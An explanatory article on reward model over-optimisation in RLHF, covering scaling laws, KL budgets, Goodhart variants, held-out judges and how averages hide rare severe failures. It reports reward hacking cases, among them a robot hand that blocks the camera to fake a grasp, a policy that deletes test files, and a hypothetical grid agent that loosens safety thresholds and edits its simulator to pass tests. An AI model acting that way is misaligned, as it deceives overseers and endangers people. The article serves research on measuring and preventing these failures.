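# Reward model over-optimisation and the rare failures that average scores hide

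## Reward models, optimisation and average scores

Reward model over-optimisation can occur when developers train a language model to give responses that people like. People cannot judge every response during training, so developers score the responses with a reward model, a second neural network that predicts human judgement. The responses improve as the scores rise, but only up to a point, after which they get worse while the scores keep rising. Developers face a similar problem when they decide whether to release the finished model. Much of their evidence is average scores on large sets of tests, and a model with an excellent average can still, very rarely, do something disastrous.

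The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the developers fitted a reward model to those rankings. Finally, the developers adjusted the language model so that its answers would receive higher rewards. Researchers call the model being adjusted the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Some responses are likely and others very unlikely, and training changes these probabilities.

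### From comparisons to a score

A ranking has to become a number before an algorithm can maximise it. Most reward models get there through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the scores of two options to the chance that a person picks one over the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%, that a person will choose A. The reward model's penalty is then $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the labeller chooses A and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the labeller chooses B. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total penalty over all the comparisons, so the choices it predicted badly have the most influence on its scores.

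The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted rewards to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. It compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. A gap in quality shows up less sharply in people's choices when those choices are noisier. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) divide the difference by a noise scale. With a noise scale of 2, the one-point gap above predicts a 62% preference for A instead of 73%.

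### Why the score is a proxy

The developers want a good response, but they only have a prediction of which response a labeller would pick. The prediction is therefore a proxy reward, and it can fail to match the quality of the response in several places.

Some of them are mundane. The labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user meant. The reward model learned from judgements in which they put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation of the policy the developers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

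Reducing many criteria to one number also loses information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this compression. Truthfulness, tone and safety all have to fit into a single score, so very different responses can get the same one. In the paper's example, a flawed scorer rates a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument equally.

Even a reward model that predicted the labellers' choices perfectly could still reward the wrong behaviour, because people can misjudge what they see. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object and whose reward came from people watching it on a screen. The trained policy placed the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object. The original researchers fixed this by adding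 visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Some errors in the score do no harm, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. It still ranks the responses correctly, so choosing by its scores loses nothing. Errors do harm when they put a worse response above a better one.

### Two ways to optimise, and a measure of how far

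Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats, each time starting from the updated policy, so behaviour that was extremely unlikely at first can become routine.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's parameters. The system draws n responses from the policy, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 4 and scores of 0.3, 1.2, −0.5 and 0.9, the user sees the second response. Each answer then requires generating four responses. The policy could already have produced any response that best-of-n returns, so, as Wahi notes, the chance of drawing a rare response that fools the reward model depends on how likely the policy was to produce it and on how many draws the system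 makes.

To say how far either method has moved the policy, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ the optimised one, and the sum runs over all possible responses. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. Imagine a prompt with just two possible responses, one blunt and one flattering. The starting policy gives each half the time. After optimisation the flattering response appears 90% of the time. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. An unchanged policy would have a divergence of zero. For a whole policy, one averages over prompts.

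The divergence would also have been 0.37 nats if optimisation had given the *blunt* response the 90% probability instead. KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change was an improvement.

For best-of-n there is a formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 0.64 nats for n = 4 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used it as the exact value; later work that Wahi cites establishes it as an upper bound. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling tied to a number of draws, so developers commonly impose a restraint of their own. They subtract a KL penalty from the reward and maximise

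$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

in which $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\beta$ sets how expensive it is to move away from the starting policy. Aouad and colleagues write the same trade-off as a budget: get as much proxy reward as possible without exceeding a divergence of K nats. The size of that budget is one precise meaning of "how hard to optimise".

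### When the score and the quality part company

The general warning is older than language models. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The usually quoted version came later, from Keith Hoskin in 1996: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers have since divided the effect into several kinds, according to why the measure fails.

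Goodhart's law is an adage and gives no test for when over-optimisation has begun. Wahi defines over-optimisation more precisely by comparing two successive points in the process. The policy is being over-optimised if the average proxy reward, $\hat{J}$, has risen while the average true quality, $J$, assessed independently, has fallen. Detecting this therefore requires a second measurement that the policy has not been optimised against. Experiments often use the gold reward, the score from a fixed and stronger judge that stands in for true quality.

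A proxy score can also rise while quality stays the same. Wahi describes a production system whose developers improved it by revising its instructions. One revision raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, but its precision at finding defects, its actual task, had not changed. This is not over-optimisation under the definition above, because quality did not fall. It falls under the wider term reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies whenever a policy improves a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts rather than by improving the intended outcome.

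Over-optimisation and overfitting need different remedies, though people who know some machine learning tend to confuse them. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on fresh examples of the same task. A held-out test set exposes this. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that an over-optimised policy passes that check, because its reward-model scores improve on held-out prompts too. The policy has become better at earning reward, but the reward is the wrong measure. Testing it on more prompts of the same sort, with the same reward model, would only show the same improvement. Gao and colleagues prefer to see overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. That is compatible with Lambert's distinction, but separating overfitting from over-optimisation makes it easier to decide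 which second measurement to take.

A bug in a grader is a different problem. A program that marks coding exercises might report a pass whenever the test file is missing. A policy that deletes the test file would then score perfectly, and the fix is to repair the program. Dharna and colleagues separate cases like this, in which the training environment has a flaw, from cases in which the scoring rule works as written but rewards the wrong thing. Their standard example of a wrong rule is the video game CoastRunners, in which players are meant to win a boat race but earn points for hitting targets along the course. The game worked as programmed, but a trained agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It averaged 20 percent more points than human players without finishing the race.

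The border is fuzzy, as they admit, and fixing one kind of flaw can expose the other. After researchers closed a loophole in the rewards of a StarCraft II training environment, the agents found a way to break the simulator. A learned reward model is harder to repair than either because its errors are spread across millions or billions of parameters, with no single faulty line of code to fix.

### Averages in the release decision

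An aggregate score summarises a trained policy's test results in one number, usually an average or the share of tests passed. The InstructGPT paper, for instance, reported how often labellers preferred a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline.

Developers use such scores to decide which version of a model to release. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, chose a version with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over others that did best on chat tests graded by a language model. Companies also compare a new version with the old one by showing both to users and counting which they prefer. Outsiders read the scores too. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. An experimental version tuned for Arena voters had earned that place, and the model Meta released to the public later ranked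 far lower.

Even when an average describes the right model, it can mislead because it combines unlike results. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling different findings of reward hacking into one rate, since each depends on its task and on the software around the model. The InstructGPT labellers rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7 and separately recorded whether it gave harmful advice. A high mean quality score does not show how often they found harmful advice.

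The gap matters most for agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer through tools. For example, a user might ask an agent to clear the temporary files out of a project folder. The agent does this well in many sessions, but in one it also deletes a neighbouring folder that holds the only copy of some customer records.

If the test checks only whether the temporary files are gone, that session counts as a success. If a stricter test marks it as failed, losing the records lowers the average exactly as much as overlooking a temporary file would. To see the difference, someone has to read the transcript, the full record of the session with its tool calls and their results.

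A rare severe failure is a behaviour that happens too infrequently to move the average but is damaging or irreversible when it does. Such failures make release decisions hard because they are serious but easy to miss in testing. Many rare faults, such as an occasional clumsy sentence, are not severe. Frequent severe failures are easier to detect. If an agent deleted the wrong folder in every other session, almost any test that looked for the fault would find it.

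Averages also affect training, because reinforcement learning maximises *expected* reward. A small gain on many ordinary prompts can therefore outweigh a terrible response to an unusual one. Dharna and colleagues describe agents for the board game Diplomacy whose strategies earned more on average than cautious human play but left little margin for things going wrong. People training a model use average proxy reward as a stand-in for true quality when they decide how hard to optimise. Those releasing it must then decide whether a good average is reason enough, even though it may have to stand in for how the model behaves in the few sessions where a mistake cannot be undone.

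## Measuring how far the reward score departs from true quality

Checking the proxy reward against true quality requires people to rate the policy's responses at many points during optimisation, and small differences between those points only show up after thousands of ratings. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided collecting so many human ratings by using a second reward model in place of people. Their paper began the quantitative study of over-optimisation, and most later experiments reuse its design with other models, training methods or kinds of score.

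### A reward model in place of people

The experiment defines true quality as the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and always marked the higher-scoring response as better. They held out a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies were smaller than the gold model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies were made smaller because human preferences are too complex for a real reward model to capture fully, and a small proxy is similarly limited in capturing a large gold model's scores.

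Next, the researchers optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. The gold model scored the resulting responses, but they did not use those scores in the optimisation. To make the numbers comparable, they shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the starting average. They left the KL penalty off in the main runs because they had found no measurable benefit from it at a given divergence.

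Best-of-n would be wasteful to measure directly, since a single data point at n = 1,000 costs a thousand responses. The researchers used an estimator that gets every value of n from one pool. For each prompt, draw N responses, rank them by proxy score, and average over all the subsets of size n that the pool contains:

$$\hat{R}(n) = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{n}} \sum_{i=n}^{N} \binom{i-1}{n-1}\, g_{(i)}$$

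Here $g_{(i)}$ is the gold score of the response with the i-th lowest proxy score. For n = 2, a pool of four responses contains six possible pairs. The response with the highest proxy score ranks first in three of them, the next in two and the third in one, so their gold scores get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

In both kinds of run, the gold reward first rose with the proxy reward, then peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

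### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found a formula for each method. Both formulas use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, because KL behaves like a squared distance.

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The logarithm is natural. The coefficient α mostly sets how steeply gold reward rises, and β how strongly it turns back down. Each combination of method and reward model has its own fitted values of α and β.

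The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Its height there is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The best-of-n formula, KL = log n − (n−1)/n, converts this divergence into a number of draws.

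| Draws (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten draws. The curve is very flat near its peak. Going from 147 draws to 1,000 loses only 0.05 standard deviations, so a team with a noisy measurement could pass the peak without noticing. Losing the entire gain would take 24 million draws per prompt, which is impractical.

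For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$. It reaches zero at the peak, $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$, where the gain is $\beta d$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta)$, which is about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL, so the descent is more gradual than for best-of-n. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 0.82 and returns to zero at 55 nats. Coefficients from one method can't be used in the other's formula. For example, the table's α = 1 and β = 0.25 would put a reinforcement learning peak at about 403 nats.

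The best-of-n law has stronger support than the reinforcement learning law. The researchers chose its form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where the law predicted the new gold scores well. They chose the form of the reinforcement learning law after trying several, and they say it probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They did check that a curve fitted at low KL extrapolated to higher KL.

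They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This makes the laws harder to use in practice, because the proxy score is the one a developer can see, and fitting α and β requires gold scores.

### What changes the peak

With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, larger proxy reward models raised the best attainable gold reward. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β had to change. This regularity lets a developer estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments on smaller ones.

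More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Training for four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, whereas one pass over four times as many raised it substantially. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. Aouad and colleagues have since derived and tested a law for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support.

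The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but it did not exploit the proxy sooner. Both peaked at nearly the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers compared only two sizes, though, and later results differ. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes against language-model judges. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other, but the earlier result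 looks more like a feature of one set-up than a general rule.

### The same rise and fall in other methods

A natural response to these results is to remove the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes from the starting policy. Because no separate network gives out scores, there may seem to be nothing to over-optimise.

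Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters under seven strengths of KL restraint, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell. Runs with looser restraint often did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline.

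The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall in win rate, but they don't show which of the two formulas describes it.

Rafailov and colleagues also show how a policy can go wrong with no reward model to exploit. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons. One labeller preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two responses minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which appears in no comparison.

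Another response is to keep the reward model and retrain it on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their law that if k rounds of retraining share the same total distance and the coefficients stay constant, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a gold model supplying the labels. Most of their variants gained little after the third round. The reward models became more robust from round to round, contrary to the assumption of constant coefficients, but some over-optimisation remained in every variant after the fourth.

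Wang and colleagues conclude from this literature that the eventual decline is "a structural guarantee", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on an AI judge's scores of medical answers against a written list of criteria. With a weak judge, performance on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a much stronger judge, performance was still improving when training ended. Raychev and colleagues loosened the KL restraint fiftyfold, and gold scores rose along with proxy scores. Perhaps performance would have declined if these runs had continued, but developers also stop training at some point, and a decline that would only come later does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* concludes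 more carefully that studies with such different tasks and judges can support common mechanisms but not a universal law.

### Why KL is a poor gauge across methods

KL divergence works as a horizontal axis when every point on the curve comes from the same method, but it is misleading for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, and also to do the same damage. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas that of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows about 60,000 draws in best-of-n, but may stop a reinforcement learning run that is still improving.

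Plotting gold reward against proxy reward, without KL, brought the two methods' curves much closer together, though they still did not coincide. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two scores early on, but later reached the higher peak gold reward.

Changes that don't affect quality also increase KL divergence. If a policy opens half its responses with "Certainly" before training and all of them that way afterward, that change alone adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is more than the total for best-of-4. A small, well-aimed change can affect quality far more with the same KL.

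A legal-reasoning experiment shows how soon quality can fall. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for the number of citations, the density of legal jargon and the length of the response. They tested it on 84 held-out questions at three early checkpoints.

| Training step | Reported KL | Proxy reward | Held-out accuracy |
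|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Accuracy fell by a third while the KL stayed below 0.01. If that KL is in nats per response, it looks too small for such a large fall. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that the probability of any outcome can differ between two policies by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.0073 nats that is 6 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 17. Chance may explain some of the gap, since the fall amounts to 14 questions, and so may the use of training prompts for the KL and held-out prompts for accuracy. More likely, the logged KL is an average per token, though the paper does not specify the unit. Responses averaged 136 tokens near the start of training, so 0.0073 nats per token would be about one nat per response, roughly the KL of drawing six responses and keeping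 the best.

One nat is a very small KL divergence, and in the worked example above, gold reward is still climbing steeply there. Here accuracy was already falling, because the proxy had never measured correctness and so there was no early period when both could improve. A KL limit taken from someone else's curve would not have revealed this decline, and one taken without checking the units could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

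The study is small, with a single training run and a deliberately bad reward. Guessing would score 0.50 on yes-or-no questions. The most dramatic result was a drop in accuracy to 0.072 on a larger set of 320 questions by the end of training, but this was mainly because answers were missing. Responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, and the share that included the required answer line fell from 90% to 11%. The policy may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have run out of tokens before giving one.

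### What a gold model leaves out

Every gold-model curve depends on treating one model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers the mismatch between proxy and labels but not the one between labels and what people want. In an example from their appendix, the prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten sampled responses, the proxy picked "A sponge", the right answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000, it picked a response about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

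The labels are also unrealistically consistent. A gold model that always prefers its higher-scoring response gives the same pair the same label every time, while InstructGPT's human labellers often disagreed with one another. To address this, Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They still found their main trend, with a slightly looser fit, but left testing with human preferences to future work.

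A harder problem is that gold and proxy models may make the same mistakes. In the original experiment, both belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. If a policy exploits a weakness they have in common, both scores rise and the curve shows no sign of a problem. Raychev and colleagues found something similar. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on Reddit votes for short stories, and it agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. In seven of eight matched settings, it rated policies trained by judges that gave only a verdict above those trained by judges that reasoned first. The researchers then had a different judge model compare the policies in two of these settings. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model's ratings implied that the favoured policies should win about 60 of 80 comparisons, but they won 42, little better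 than chance.

The scoring criteria can hide a problem as effectively as the scorer can. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their policies with a panel of three frontier models from different companies, whose verdicts agreed with those of human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. The panel preferred the trained policy when it applied the criteria used in training, but judges without the criteria preferred the model from before training, even when the training judge was strong. The trained policy's answers were more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

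All these curves plot averages, a further limit that a better gold model would not remove. The riddle's gold score rose, fell and rose again as n increased, while the curve averaged over many questions was smooth, which suggests how much an average can hide. Averages hide rare failures almost completely. Suppose one response in 10,000 is so bad that it deserves a score 20 standard deviations below the rest. It lowers the mean by only 0.002, whereas even the difference between 147 and 1,000 draws in the worked example was 0.05. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, over a million in all. A one-in-10,000 failure would have occurred about a hundred times in that pool without visibly changing the published curves.

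### Running the measurement with a held-out judge

A team training against its own reward model can draw similar curves using a judge that plays no part in training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a good template in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they had the current policy answer a fixed set of prompts from a different benchmark. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, then graded the same answers. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive for grading every training response but not for an occasional check.

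Both scores rose at first. Near step 240 the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then started to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240, according to the held-out judge, which was the better of the two. On science questions, the held-out judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The sign of over-optimisation is that the held-out judge's score starts to fall while the training judge's score keeps rising. The size of the gap between them is weak evidence, because one judge may score everything higher. If the training judge always gave ten points too many, the two curves would run in parallel, and no constant bias in either judge could make them move in opposite directions. However, a bias that depends on what the policy does could have that effect. For example, a held-out judge that scores long answers lower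 would show a decline whenever answers got longer, even if they were also getting better. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at which criteria the training judge was wrongly crediting, and found that they pointed to formulaic shortcuts.

The held-out judge should have as little as possible in common with the training reward. Sahoo and Shenk built a warning score for lawyerly-looking text, but it failed because it depended mostly on length, which the training reward already encouraged. It helps to use a judge from a different model family, or one that is not given the training criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two such judges because the training score was "guaranteed to rise" whatever happened to quality. They confirmed a small but real improvement. People should also grade a sample of responses from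 late in training, because the judge's scores may match theirs on the starting policy's responses but not on the strange ones that optimisation produces.

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes differences easier to detect, but small differences still require many prompts. If the change in score on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing a true gain of 1.00 from one of 0.95 at two standard errors takes about 1,600 prompts. A few hundred are enough to detect a collapse, but not to locate the exact peak of a flat curve. Picking the checkpoint that the held-out judge scores highest also mildly optimises against that judge, so the chosen checkpoint needs to be re-evaluated on fresh prompts, preferably with a different judge.

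A team without the budget for frequent judging can use a less expensive measure. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the policy the grading criteria in its prompt, collected its answers, and measured the probability that the same policy assigned to those answers *without* the criteria. In their four runs, this probability peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training. This measure cannot detect faults in the criteria because it uses them as the definition of a good answer.

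Finally, someone should read the responses. When Raychev and colleagues looked at the stories from one of their highly rated checkpoints, they found that 94% began with the same line, a problem that was not apparent from either the proxy score or the gold score.

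## Why the gap opens, and how a rare bad output can spread while the average improves

Random noise in a reward model explains why a policy's true quality falls short of its score, but it takes another kind of error to explain why quality eventually goes down. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More than one can occur in the same training run.

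### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. If a system draws 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, that response is probably good, but the reward model has probably overrated it too. This is called the regressional effect, and it occurs with any inexact measure.

The extremal effect appears when optimisation pushes responses outside the range that the reward model's training data covered. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons. The reward model may then score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where readers benefit. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Manheim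 and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the data covered too narrow a range to show the true pattern from cases where the pattern itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows.

Length can also illustrate the causal effect. Informative answers tend to be long because they contain more information, so length accompanies quality without producing it. A policy rewarded for length can pad its answers without making them more informative. Gao and colleagues use the term "causal" for any selection on such a feature, but Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for interventions that change the causal structure. Best-of-n only selects among drafts, so the longer draft may still be the more informative one. Reinforcement learning, however, can teach the policy to pad, and length then no longer indicates how informative an answer is.

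The adversarial effect involves a second agent with its own goals. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, this agent ties its goal to the error in someone else's measure. For example, a policy might have acquired the goal of promoting a certain product, and do so only in flattering answers, which the reward model overrates. Developers who keep the highest-scoring answers will then keep the promotions too, even though the reward model never scored promotion.

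Incentives can have a similar result. In the story that gave the "cobra effect" its name, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical modern equivalent, in which a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments, because their models were not capable enough. They warned that the fitted laws might break down once models became capable enough.

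### Why noise alone causes no decline

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the regressional effect in a simple case. Let $X$ be the true quality of a response, and let its proxy reward be $X + Z$, where $Z$ is an error independent of $X$. If both are normally distributed, the expected quality of a response with proxy reward $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

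The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose both averages are zero and the two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. A response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. The shortfall grows from 1 to 3, but expected quality still rises. The fraction is positive whenever quality varies, so extra noise flattens the line but cannot make it slope downwards.

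The gold reward in their experiments did turn downwards, so either the errors broke the formula's assumptions or another Goodhart effect was present. The researchers think the cause was mainly the extremal effect. They interpret α in their fitted laws as reflecting the regressional shortfall and β as reflecting failures outside the reward model's training range. This interpretation fits their finding that β shrank smoothly as reward models grew, since larger models should be more robust on unfamiliar inputs. It also implies that retraining the reward model between rounds cannot remove the regressional part. However, it is based on the fitted curves, and the experiments did not isolate one kind of error from another.

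### When the errors have heavy tails

The formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find only a weak Goodhart effect when errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality, the measure and the goal are *negatively* correlated among the highest scores.

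Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty would help in that situation. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Their first theorem shows that if the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average proxy reward, however high, and any KL divergence from the starting policy, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that divergence.

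The proof builds such a policy by choosing a very high reward $t$ and raising the probability of responses that score above it to $1/t$, while barely changing the rest of the distribution. This adds about $t \times 1/t = 1$ to the average reward, or somewhat more because the responses score above $t$. The divergence depends on how rare those responses were originally. The table compares a power-law tail, where the chance of exceeding $t$ starts at $1/t^3$, with an exponential tail, where it starts at $e^{-t}$.

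| Reward threshold $t$ | New share of responses above it | KL with power-law tail (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In every row the average reward rises by between 1.0 and 1.5. With the exponential tail, this always requires a substantial divergence, because responses above the threshold were so improbable that producing even a small share of them is a large change from the original policy. With the power-law tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero. The policy in the last row differs from the original in one response out of a thousand and would satisfy a KL limit of 0.02 nats.

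If true quality is light-tailed, a small divergence also limits how far its average can rise, so the policy can get an enormous proxy reward while being no better than it was at the start. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", although this result alone means only that the optimisation was wasted, not that it did harm.

The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, however, including harm. If the harm done by the starting policy's responses is heavy-tailed, there are policies arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence whose average harm is arbitrarily large. Training would move towards these policies only if the reward model scored the harmful responses highly, but a small KL divergence would be no evidence that training had avoided them.

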